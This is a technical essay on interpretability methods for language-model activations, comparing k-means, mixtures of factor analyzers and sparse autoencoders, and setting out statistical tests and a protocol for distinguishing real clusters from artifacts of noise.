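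A concept may also be too weak for such methods to find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes a method that labels a dataset by searching for answers that are consistent and predict one another. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model does not rate poems higher for mentioning the sun.

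### Cutting a continuous space into cells

The error of k-means falls as K grows even when the data has no groups. If samples are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and K centroids divide it into equal arcs, the average squared distance to the nearest centroid is 0.19 for K = 4, 0.050 for K = 8 and 0.013 for K = 16. As on the clock face, shifting all the borders together changes none of these values. New samples from the circle have the same average error, because they are spread evenly over the same arcs. A low error on held-out data therefore shows that the centroids cover the space well, whether or not it contains groups.

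*Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats* (Canas, Poggio and Rosasco, 2012) treats k-means as a way to approximate a continuous shape with K points. For a shape with m dimensions, the lowest possible error falls roughly in proportion to K^(−2/m). Doubling K lowers the error by about 75% on a circle, where m = 1, but by only about 5% when m = 28.

The k-means errors that Shafran and colleagues measured fit this formula well. In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean squared error per coordinate on held-out text was 7.63 with 1,000 clusters, 6.62 with 8,000 and 5.97 with 32,000. Each time the number of clusters (K) doubled, the error fell by 4.6% between 1,000 and 8,000 clusters and by 5.1% after that, as the formula predicts for a shape with 27 to 29 dimensions. The same calculation gives 20 to 28 dimensions for layer 6 of Gemma and layer 22 of Llama. If a layer contained a few thousand compact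 groups, the error would fall quickly until K reached their number and more slowly afterwards, but the measured errors show no such slowdown. They are consistent with a continuous space but don't prove it, because a very large number of groups of widely different sizes could produce an equally smooth curve.

Held-out error can also rise with K when the data has no groups, so a rise does not show that K has passed the true number of groups. Canas and colleagues drew samples from a sphere in 20 dimensions, which has no groups. With few training samples, the held-out error first fell and then rose as they added clusters. They explain the rise with an extreme case in which two training samples come from a sphere of radius 1 in about 100 dimensions and are almost certainly nearly perpendicular. A new sample's average squared distance to the nearest centroid is about 1.5 with one centroid halfway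 between the two training samples, and about 2 with a centroid on each. The second centroid raises the error because each centroid then fits the accidental position of one sample.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found continuous arrangements in real activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences from fixed templates that varied only in one thing, such as age, temperature, colour or day of the week. When projected onto their main directions, the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Days of the week lay on a circle, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When the researchers moved an activation step by step from Wednesday's centroid to Thursday's, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

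Days of the week also show that groups and a continuous arrangement can coexist. Clustering could recover the seven days as separate groups, but a list of those groups would omit the days' order around the circle. Templates hold everything else in the sentence constant, and activations from ordinary text are unlikely to form such clean curves.

### Regions with their own directions

K-means describes every activation in a cluster by the same centroid. A mixture of factor analyzers keeps the division into regions but also describes how activations vary inside each one. This is the richer model that Shafran and colleagues trained from k-means centroids. In region k, an activation is

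x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε,

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of the matrix Wₖ are ten directions, z holds ten random coordinates with variance 1, and ε is independent noise in each coordinate. The noise variances are collected in a diagonal matrix Ψ, which all regions share. The covariance of region k is therefore Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, and the probability that an activation x belongs to it is

Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ),

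where πₖ is the share of region k in the mixture and N is the Gaussian density. Long distances along a region's ten directions count for little, and distances across them count for more. K-means treats all directions alike, so it may cut a long, thin group into several pieces that the mixture can keep together.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve such mixtures, covering two layers of Gemma and two of Llama with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. They trained each one on 100 million activations from the Pile, a large collection of texts. As described earlier, the result depended on where training started. That comparison did not test whether two runs grouped the same activations together, so the borders between regions could also change from run to run.

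Some regions are narrow and collect a single token or phrase, such as the word "National" in various contexts, while others are broad and cover a theme such as film genres. A language model labelled the regions as broad or narrow, and its labels matched those of three people on all 29 regions in a sample. In Gemma, the share of narrow regions grew as the number of regions increased, while in Llama most regions stayed broad even with 32,000. The change in Gemma is consistent with the mixture dividing the same space more finely, but the mixture could also be separating real subgroups.

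Shafran and colleagues then tested whether neighbouring regions share a theme. They took 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions and used a language model to compare each one's typical contexts with those of its three nearest neighbours. In this comparison, 61% had at least one neighbour with the same theme, 36% had at least two and 20% had three. Other themes are therefore also spread over several regions, as emotions were in the earlier example. The study did not test randomly chosen pairs of regions, which would probably share a theme much less often.

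The next table compares the reconstruction errors of k-means and the mixture with those of a sparse autoencoder.

| Layer | K-means, 32,000 clusters | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 32,000 regions | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

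A thousand regions with ten directions each use 11,000 vectors and describe the activations at least as well as 32,000 centroids. Much of the improvement k-means gets from adding clusters therefore comes from approximating continuous variation, which a few local directions capture with fewer vectors. Shafran and colleagues write that the autoencoders have the lowest error in every setting, but in their own figures the largest mixture has lower error in two of the four layers.

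### Are the regions needed?

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the model uses the regions. Shafran and colleagues therefore tested whether their mixtures could locate a specific piece of information in the model. In each test, a method has to find the part of the activation that carries the information, and it scores well if changing that part changes the model's answer as intended. They used two benchmarks. RAVEL covers the continent, language and country of places, and MCQA covers the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For these tests, Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures on the benchmarks' own data, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, then trained a mask to select the useful centres and directions.

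They also tried two reduced versions. One used only the regions' centres. The other was a single factor model for the whole space, with as many directions as one region of the mixture. The table shows accuracy in percent for Gemma. PCA and the single factor model have no regions. DAS, the strongest method, uses labelled data to learn its directions.

| Task | Single factor model | Centres only | Full mixture | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | DAS |
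|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, continent | same as mixture | 86 | 85.7 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 84.2 |
| RAVEL, language | same as mixture | 64 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 69.7 |
| RAVEL, country | same as mixture | 59 | 60.0 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 67.7 |
| MCQA | 35.0 | 39 | 80.2 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 92.0 |

On RAVEL, the mixture clearly beats PCA and the sparse autoencoder, but its regions can't be the reason, because the single factor model does just as well without them. The mixture's centres alone also do as well. The language model's information about a place is apparently simple enough that either a few dozen centres or a few global directions can capture it.

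On MCQA, both reduced versions fail. The single factor model reaches 35% compared with the mixture's 80%, and for Llama, 34.8% compared with 70.5%. Shafran and colleagues conclude that more complex settings require local structure. But the single factor model has 25 or 50 directions in total, while the mixture has that many in each of at least 100 regions, so the single factor model may have failed for lack of regions or for lack of directions.

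The PCA results favour the second explanation. PCA has no regions either, yet it reaches 77.9% on Gemma and 74.3% on Llama, where it scores higher than the mixture. Global directions therefore carry the information about the answer's position, and a single factor model with several hundred of them might find it. The ablation shows that a few dozen global directions are too few for MCQA, but not that the activation space is divided into regions or that an analyst has to divide it to find this variable.

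### Steering towards a centre

Steering experiments give stronger practical support for regions. Shafran and colleagues moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre while the model continued the words "I think that". They tried 15 strengths for each of 250 randomly chosen centres, and a language model rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched the region's description. On Gemma, the median score for regions was about twice that for sparse autoencoder features. On Llama, it was about a third higher overall, but results were weaker in layer 8. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

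The number of regions made no consistent difference to the scores. If the mixture had found natural groups at one of the three settings, its centres would probably have worked best at that setting. Similar scores are easier to explain if each centre is a typical point in some part of a continuous space, which is enough for steering.

In a separate test on Gemma, adding the centre as a direction instead of moving the activation towards it halved the average score, from 0.24 to 0.12. A centre is a location that reflects everything typical of the region, including its usual grammar and style. Moving an activation halfway there also removes half of what was specific to the original text. This does little harm after "I think that", because the prompt has hardly any content. In a long conversation, the same step could erase information that the model still needs.

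### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder allows several features per activation, so it doesn't have to choose between language and sentiment. It rebuilds an activation as

x ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, the f's are learned directions, and all but a few of the weights a are zero. In the example of the four text groups, one feature could represent French and another positive sentiment. Fifteen independent concepts need about fifteen features this way, compared with 32,768 clusters for all their combinations.

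Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) relate k-means to sparse autoencoders in *SplInterp*. K-means corresponds to an autoencoder in which exactly one feature is active, always with weight 1. A sparse autoencoder also divides the space into regions, one for each set of active features, but its regions share feature vectors. With 1,000 features and two active at a time, there are up to 499,500 regions.

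Budd and colleagues also proved that if every region may have its own linear description, the most accurate model is a k-means-like partition with a separate PCA in each region, which is close to a mixture of factor analyzers. But the first direction in one region doesn't correspond to the first direction in the next. If politeness shifts activations in the same way in thousands of regions, the mixture has to learn that direction separately in each one, without connecting the copies, while a sparse autoencoder can learn it once.

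In exchange, the mixture describes each activation more briefly, as a region centre plus an offset within the region, whereas an autoencoder adds up many features. Shafran and colleagues decomposed 50 activations with each method and had each part judged on whether it made sense in context. Weighted by size, 96% of the mixture's parts did, compared with 29% for the autoencoders. The two figures are not fully comparable, because human annotators judged the mixture's offsets by looking at neighbouring examples, while a language model judged the autoencoder features from existing automatic descriptions, some of which may have been poor.

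Sparse autoencoders also cut continuous concepts into arbitrary pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that when autoencoders with 4, 8 or 24 features are trained on points from a circle, each feature responds to its own arc, and more arcs slightly lower the loss. A large autoencoder may therefore use more features to divide a common concept into finer pieces and miss rarer concepts.

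Bhalla and colleagues describe a better solution in which a small, fixed group of features spans the whole curve, and their weights vary smoothly along it. In synthetic data with known shapes, autoencoders came closest to this with about four active features. With fewer, they broke the shapes into unrelated pieces, and with more, many redundant features responded to each point. On real language models, Bhalla and colleagues mostly found a mixture of shared and local features. They argue that repeated training runs may produce different features because several ways of dividing a curve are equally valid, just as the arcs on a circle can start anywhere.

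The best method depends on whether the concepts exclude one another. A token is only one word, and a text usually has one main topic, so regions can describe these properties well. Language, sentiment and politeness occur together in every combination, so features that can be active at the same time suit them better.

The two approaches can also be combined by clustering features instead of activations. Bhalla and colleagues grouped autoencoder features by which ones tend to occur together and which tend to exclude each other. On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true shapes. An activation can then have features from several groups, so it no longer needs a single label. In real models, the method found known continuous concepts and some new ones, but Bhalla and colleagues consider it unreliable as long as many features respond to a mixture of concepts.

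## How can a real grouping be told from one produced by noise?

An analyst can tell a real grouping from noise only by comparing the activations with other data put through the same steps. Noise alone can produce centroids that resemble familiar concepts, partitions that recur in every run, and differences between clusters that look highly significant. Several tests can rule out a partition that reflects only the clustering algorithm's starting point, but few can distinguish real groups from arbitrary divisions of a continuous space.

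### Portraits from pure noise

In *Confirmation Bias in Gaussian Mixture Models*, Balanov, Bendory and Huleihel (2024) generated two million 100-by-100-pixel images of pure noise. They ran one step of k-means on the images, with portraits of 12 mathematicians as the starting centroids. The averages of the 12 clusters looked like the portraits, although none of the noise images contained a face.

The assignment step causes this by putting each image in the cluster of the portrait with which it has the highest inner product (the nearest portrait, if all portraits have equal length). By chance, every noise image is slightly more similar to some portraits than to others. The images in one cluster therefore share a small component along the same portrait, and averaging them cancels everything else.

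For two templates x₀ and x₁ of length 1 and noise of variance 1, Balanov and colleagues proved that the average of the first cluster converges to

(x₀ − x₁) / √(π(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the inner product of the templates. If the templates are perpendicular, this average has a cosine of 0.71 with x₀. With L uncorrelated templates, the cosine rises to √(1 − 1/L), or 0.96 for 12 templates. Templates that resemble one another leave a weaker trace on average.

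These are limits for unlimited data. With c samples per cluster in d dimensions, the average also contains leftover noise with a squared length of about d/c. For the portraits this is 0.06, while the squared component along the template is about 2.7. More samples shrink the noise and make the resemblance clearer. Self-influence, which freezes Lloyd's algorithm, fades as clusters grow, so template bias can affect datasets large enough to avoid freezing.

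Balanov and colleagues analysed a single step, but the later steps are easy to work out for two clusters. If the data are one Gaussian cloud with covariance Σ, centred on the origin, and the centroids lie at v and −v, the next centroids lie along Σv. When the variance is equal in all directions, Σv points the same way as v, and the border between the clusters never moves. Otherwise the centroids turn towards the direction of greatest variance. If that variance is at least twice any other, ten steps shrink the centroids' components in other directions about a thousandfold relative to their component in that direction. The starting centroids then no longer matter, but the border still runs through the middle of a single cloud.

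A template can also influence the estimate after many steps of EM. *Expectation-Maximization for Low-SNR Multi-Reference Alignment* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2026) studied EM for signals that appear at unknown shifts. On pure noise with unlimited samples, the estimate keeps the template's Fourier phases, which carry most of an image's recognizable outlines. A Fourier component of magnitude a shrinks slowly, to a/√(1 + 2Ta²) after T iterations, so a component with a = 1 still has about 7% of its magnitude after 100 iterations. With finite samples, the phases gradually drift from the template's.

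### Concept examples as starting points

The same thing can happen when an analyst starts k-means from examples of known concepts. Suppose the analyst averages the activations for each of 12 concepts, uses these averages as seeds, and assigns 48,000 other activations to them. If the 48,000 activations were pure noise in 4,096 dimensions and the seeds were uncorrelated and equally long, each new centroid would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.82 with its seed. High similarity between seeds and final centroids is therefore not evidence that the concepts form clusters. The analyst has to run k-means from the same seeds on artificial noise and count only the similarity beyond what the noise produces.

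Random starting points do not help if the concept has already influenced which samples enter the dataset. In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026) searched pure-noise microscope images for patches that matched any of 20 views of a known molecule. They gave the 200,000 selected patches to a standard classification program without any reference image, and the class averages resembled the 20 views because the patches had been selected to match them. For a template of length 1 and noise of variance 1, patches selected for scoring above 3.8 on the template have an average score of about 4.0. An analyst who keeps only the tokens with the highest scores on a "deception" direction and then clusters them may find "deception" clusters for the same reason.

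Naming the clusters can introduce another selection effect, because the person or language model choosing the names is often given only the members closest to the centroid. If the centroid still resembles its seed, those members resemble the seed too, and they look more uniform than the cluster as a whole.

### Concept discovery in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether concept discovery needs a trained network. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other texts.

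On the largest model, descriptions of features from trained and random networks scored about equally well, but on small models, those from random networks scored lower. As a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random input vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random networks' good scores therefore depend on structure in the text that random weights preserve, mainly that the same token always starts from the same vector.

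The range of tokens that features responded to did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range in deeper layers, while in random networks they mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average description scores can't show whether autoencoders learn anything from trained models, not that the autoencoders learn nothing.

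In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. Across several such baselines, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 versus 0.90 for fully trained ones on interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on editing facts in the model.

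Directions that stay near their random start are the closest parallel to centroids that hardly move. The parallel is imperfect because a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can still have a component of 0.6 in an orthogonal direction. In thousands of dimensions, that is enough to point clearly towards a concept.

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them frequent ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. So a good fit is weak evidence that a method has found the true components.

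Neither study clustered activations, so their scores do not apply directly to clusters. But even a random network would produce clusters of repeated words, and these can be easy to name for the same reason. They can also be real groups, since the repetitions lie close together. Comparison with a random-weight network therefore can't rule out any of the three outcomes for a set of activations, but it does show whether the grouping depends on something the network has learned.

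### Did the algorithm leave its starting partition?

The test that takes the least compute is to run Lloyd's algorithm from a random partition and compute the NMI between that partition and the result. A score near 1 means the algorithm barely changed the partition it started from. A score at chance level rules this out, but the resulting clusters could still be either real groups or arbitrary cells.

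The chance level of normalized mutual information (NMI) can be far above 0. Two unrelated partitions of 20,000 samples into 400 equal clusters have an NMI of about 0.36, because each cluster has only 50 members. The analyst should estimate this level by shuffling the cluster labels.

If the run starts from individual samples, the starting partition to compare with the final one is the partition after the first assignment step. High agreement is then harder to interpret, because either the partition froze or the samples were chosen so well that it was nearly correct from the start. A random starting partition avoids this ambiguity because it could be correct only by luck.

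Running Hartigan's algorithm from the final partition is a useful second check, because it corrects for each sample's pull on its own centroid. If many samples move, Lloyd's algorithm stopped too early, even if the objective barely falls. If few move, freezing is unlikely in small clusters. The check adds little when clusters contain thousands of samples.

### Agreement across random starts

Another test computes the normalized mutual information (NMI) between the partitions produced from different random starts. If the starts are independent, agreement well above chance rules out a partition that reflects only the starting point, but it doesn't show that the borders between clusters are real.

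When there are many clusters, two partitions can have high normalized mutual information (NMI) even if their borders are arbitrary. Suppose points spread evenly around a circle are divided into K equal arcs, and a second partition puts its borders halfway between those of the first. Each arc then overlaps equally with two arcs of the other partition, and the NMI is 1 − ln 2/ln K. For K = 1,000 that is 0.90, although the partitions share no borders. If each cluster instead overlaps equally with m clusters of the other partition, the NMI is 1 − ln m/ln K, which is still 0.67 for K = 1,000 and m = 10.

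Even perfect agreement between the partitions found in different samples doesn't show that the groups are real. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) proved that this agreement, called stability, depends only on the objective when samples are large. An algorithm that finds the best partition is stable if one partition is better than all others, and unstable if several are equally good. A single elongated Gaussian cloud has only one best division into two halves, so the result is perfectly stable even though there are no groups. Real groups can also give an unstable result. If three equal groups lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle and K = 2, there are three equally good ways to merge two of them.

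*Clustering Stability* (2010) points out that because real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, ideal k-means should be stable for any number of clusters once the sample is large enough. This undermines the common practice of choosing the number of clusters that gives the most stable result.

However, Lloyd's algorithm is not ideal, and its dependence on the starting centroids can make stability more informative. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) shows that when groups are well separated, the result depends mainly on how many starting centroids fall into each group. With too many clusters, the extra centroids end up in different groups in different runs, so the partitions disagree. If the starting centroids are chosen suitably, the most stable K is therefore often the true number of groups. But this argument assumes that the groups are well separated,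 which an analyst of activations usually wants to establish.

Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that the best partition is stable if few samples lie near its borders. They also gave counterexamples to the converse, so a stable partition can have borders that run through dense regions.

### Transfer to new samples

An analyst can also test whether the partition carries over to new data. In *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, Tibshirani and Walther (2005) cluster a training set and a test set separately, then also assign each test sample to its nearest training centroid. For each test cluster, they compute the share of sample pairs in which both samples are assigned to the same training centroid. The prediction strength is the lowest share among the test clusters. They suggest choosing the largest number of clusters, K, for which the prediction strength exceeds 0.8 or 0.9.

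An earlier study had described at least four classes in gene measurements from 85 breast cancer patients. Hierarchical clustering of the same data reached a prediction strength of only 0.53 for two clusters and 0.34 for four. Tibshirani and Walther add that a method that builds clusters from the bottom up may be unsuited to finding a few large groups.

Counting the pairs of points that stay together is a stricter test than NMI when there are many clusters. On the circle with shifted borders, only half of the pairs stay together, whatever the value of K. The share is a tenth if each cell overlaps equally with ten others, and about 1/K if both partitions are random. Good transfer therefore rules out a frozen partition and cells whose borders change from sample to sample, but not an elongated cloud, which k-means cuts in nearly the same place in every large sample.

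With hundreds of clusters, a single bad one can make the minimum score low, so the distribution of scores across clusters is more useful. The data should also be split by document rather than by token. Otherwise, near-copies from the same passage end up on both sides and make the clusters seem to transfer better than they do.

### Comparison with data that have no groups

The remaining risk is a continuous cloud that gives stable, transferable clusters. An analyst can check for this by clustering artificial data without groups and comparing the results. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the gap statistic, which compares the k-means objective J with its value on reference data:

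gap(K) = average of log J on the reference data − log J on the real data.

A large gap statistic means K clusters fit the real data better than they fit reference data without groups. The reference is usually a uniform distribution over a box. The *clusGap* function, as described in R Documentation, can align this box with either the original coordinates or the principal components. Activations don't fill a box evenly, so a Gaussian cloud with their covariance is a stricter reference.

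SigClust, a test that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses such a cloud for two clusters. Its measure is the cluster index, the k-means objective for K = 2 divided by the total sum of squares around the overall mean. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, describe the procedure:

1. Compute the cluster index of the data.
2. Estimate the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along the principal directions.
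3. Draw many artificial datasets of the same size from a Gaussian with these variances.
4. Compute the cluster index of each one.
5. Take the share of artificial datasets with an index at least as low as the real one as the p-value.

The analyst needs only the variances because rotating the data doesn't change the index. For a large sample from a single Gaussian, Huang and colleagues proved that the best split has an index of

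1 − (2/π) × λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

If the main direction accounts for 10% of the variance, the index is about 0.936 even when the data has no groups. If the data instead formed two equal groups, and the difference between them were the only variation along this direction, the index would fall only to 0.9. *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019) derives the distribution of the index in large samples, assuming that the two largest variances differ. If they were equal, several splits would be equally good.

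Estimating the variances is hard when there are more dimensions than samples, as in a small study with contrast pairs. In an example with 50 samples and 1,000 dimensions, Huang and colleagues set ten variances to 100 and the rest to 1. Their limit formula gives sample variances of around 120 for those ten. The original SigClust replaces very small estimates with a background noise level. If one direction dominates, this understates that direction's share of the total variance, and the test reports groups too often. Subtracting a constant from the large estimates corrects this, but the corrected test is too lenient when no direction stands out. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two versions.

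A significant result only means that the data are not a single Gaussian. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that data from a uniform or heavy-tailed distribution may also fail to count as one cluster. So can data that lie on a curve. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best split into halves has an index of 1 − 4/π², or 0.595, compared with 0.682 for a Gaussian with the same covariance. With enough data, the test will therefore reject the Gaussian even though the circle has no groups. The days of the week and other concepts that lie on curves could produce this result.

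The test can also miss real groups that are small, because they change the index very little. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) gives an example in which conventional SigClust fails to confirm a split between a few outliers and the rest of the data. The test may therefore miss groups that correspond to rare concepts. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends the comparison with a single Gaussian to the splits in the tree that agglomerative clustering produces.

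For a partition into hundreds of clusters, the analyst can generate one large Gaussian copy of the dataset and repeat every measurement on it, including agreement across starts and transfer. If the groups are real, the original dataset should have fewer held-out activations near the borders between clusters (almost equally close to their two nearest centroids) than the copy does.

Shuffling is a simpler way to make comparison data, but it can change the data too much or too little. If the analyst shuffles each coordinate separately across samples, the correlations disappear and the effective dimension usually rises, so clustering can freeze on the shuffled data when it would not on the real data. Shuffling the scores on each principal component separately preserves the covariance almost exactly. But if two groups differ along one component, its scores still have two peaks after shuffling,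 so the comparison data contain groups too.

### Why ordinary significance tests fail

After clustering, analysts often test whether the clusters differ, for instance in the average value of a neuron. The usual tests assume that the groups were fixed before anyone saw the data. Suppose k-means divides 100 numbers from a standard normal distribution into two clusters. It cuts them near the mean, so the halves average about 0.8 and −0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6 inside each. The difference is about 13 standard errors, so an ordinary t-test gives an extremely small p-value, even though the algorithm created the division. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) uses the term "double dipping" for using the same data to form the clusters and to test them.

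A separate test set does not solve the problem. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) reports that false positives remain extremely common even when one dataset is used to define the groups and an independent one to test the difference. In the example, a cut learned from the first 100 numbers would separate another 100 just as clearly, because each new number's value determines its side of the cut.

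Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, developed a valid test for whether two clusters found by k-means have different true means. The test compares the observed difference between the two centroids with the differences expected if the true means were equal, using only datasets that lead to the same assignments at every step of Lloyd's algorithm. To find those datasets, they move the two clusters closer together or farther apart along the line between their centroids and work out when the assignments stay the same.

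In one of their examples, the centroids are 4.37 apart, and the assignments stay the same for any distance above 3.59. The test therefore checks whether 4.37 is surprisingly large for a distance that must exceed 3.59. If each cluster has ten points, the ordinary p-value is about 10⁻²¹ and the corrected one is about 10⁻⁷, which is still significant. In their simulations on pure noise, the corrected test produced false positives only at the intended rate.

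*Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the approach to single features, such as individual coordinates of an activation. Chen and Witten's test assumes independent samples and noise of equal, known variance in every direction. Activations don't meet these assumptions. Even a valid test only rules out that two clusters have the same true mean. Two neighbouring arcs of a circle have different means, so pieces of a continuous space pass the test as easily as real groups.

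### Blind naming and interventions

Labels are more informative if the labellers also see false clusters without knowing which ones are false. The analyst can make one set by shuffling members between clusters, and another by choosing random samples as seeds and grouping each activation with its nearest seed. If labellers find themes in the shuffled groups almost as often as in the original clusters, the labels are worthless. If they reject the shuffled groups but accept the seed groups as often as k-means clusters, the labels show only that neighbouring activations have something in common.

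The samples have to be large enough to distinguish the acceptance rates for clusters and seed cells. If readers accept 87 of 100 clusters and 80 of 100 seed cells, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. At the same rates with 400 of each, it is about 2.7 standard errors.

A second reader can test a cluster's label by using it to pick out the cluster's members from a mixed list. If the other items come from random clusters, a label that captures only a broad theme is enough to succeed. Taking them from the nearest cluster is a much better test of whether the border between the two clusters has a describable meaning, because the reader has to use the label to tell their members apart.

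Interventions on the model need the same controls. If removing a centroid or steering towards it changes the model's answers more than doing the same with the centroid of a shuffled group, the clusters are unlikely to be a random split. A larger effect than with seed cells suggests that k-means has found better directions, but neither comparison shows that the borders between clusters are real.

### A protocol for one dataset

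Suppose an analyst has 40,000 activations with 2,048 dimensions from 2,000 documents and wants 400 clusters. The analyst fixes the preprocessing and the number of clusters in advance, since trying many settings and reporting the best would make every later test too lenient. The steps are:

1. Split the documents into two halves with 20,000 activations each.
2. Run Lloyd's algorithm on the first half from ten random partitions, and compare each result with its start.
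3. Run Hartigan's algorithm from each result and count the moves.
4. Compare the ten results with one another.
5. Cluster the second half separately, and check which of its pairs the centroids from the first half also put together.
6. Repeat everything on a Gaussian copy with the same covariance.
7. Mix the clusters with seed cells and shuffled groups, and have readers name them blind.

The following results are invented to show what each outcome could look like.

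| Measurement | Separate groups | Continuous space | Frozen partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMI between start and result (chance: 0.36) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Samples that move under Hartigan's algorithm | 1% | 8% | 98% |
| NMI between runs (chance: 0.36) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Pairs that stay together in a typical held-out cluster | 90% | 17% | 0.3% |
| Objective compared with the Gaussian copy | 12% lower | 5% lower | equal |
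| Held-out samples near a border, compared with the copy | one fifth as many | about as many | about as many |
| Readers find a theme in clusters / seed cells | 90% / 70% | 85% / 84% | 6% / 60% |

In the frozen case, the first two rows are enough to stop the analysis, but they do not mean that the activations lack groups. The analyst could undo any whitening, use fewer clusters or switch to Hartigan's algorithm, then start again from step 2. If the runs had started from random samples, readers would accept the frozen clusters as often as the seed cells, so the naming test alone would not reveal the problem.

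In the continuous case, the NMI of 0.70 between runs is what results when each cell in one run overlaps equally with about six in the other, even though it looks high. About one in six pairs stay together, which is consistent with this. The objective is lower than in the Gaussian copy because the data are curved or have heavy tails. The decisive results are that samples are as common near the cell borders as they are in the copy, and that readers accept seed cells just as often.

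The results in the first column are convincing because they also differ from those of the Gaussian copy. If the copy also had an NMI of 0.95 between runs and kept 90% of pairs together, the data would probably be a single cloud with a few dominant directions. Results can also vary between clusters in the same dataset. For example, 50 clusters might keep nearly all their pairs together and have few samples near their borders, while the other 350 behave like cells. The analyst should then report the tests for each cluster instead of an average.

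For clusters that pass, the analyst can run the same texts through a copy of the network with random weights. If the same groups appear there, they are real but probably consist of repeated words, and the network did not have to learn them. If they appear only in the trained network, the analyst can then intervene on their centroids, using the centroids of seed cells as controls.
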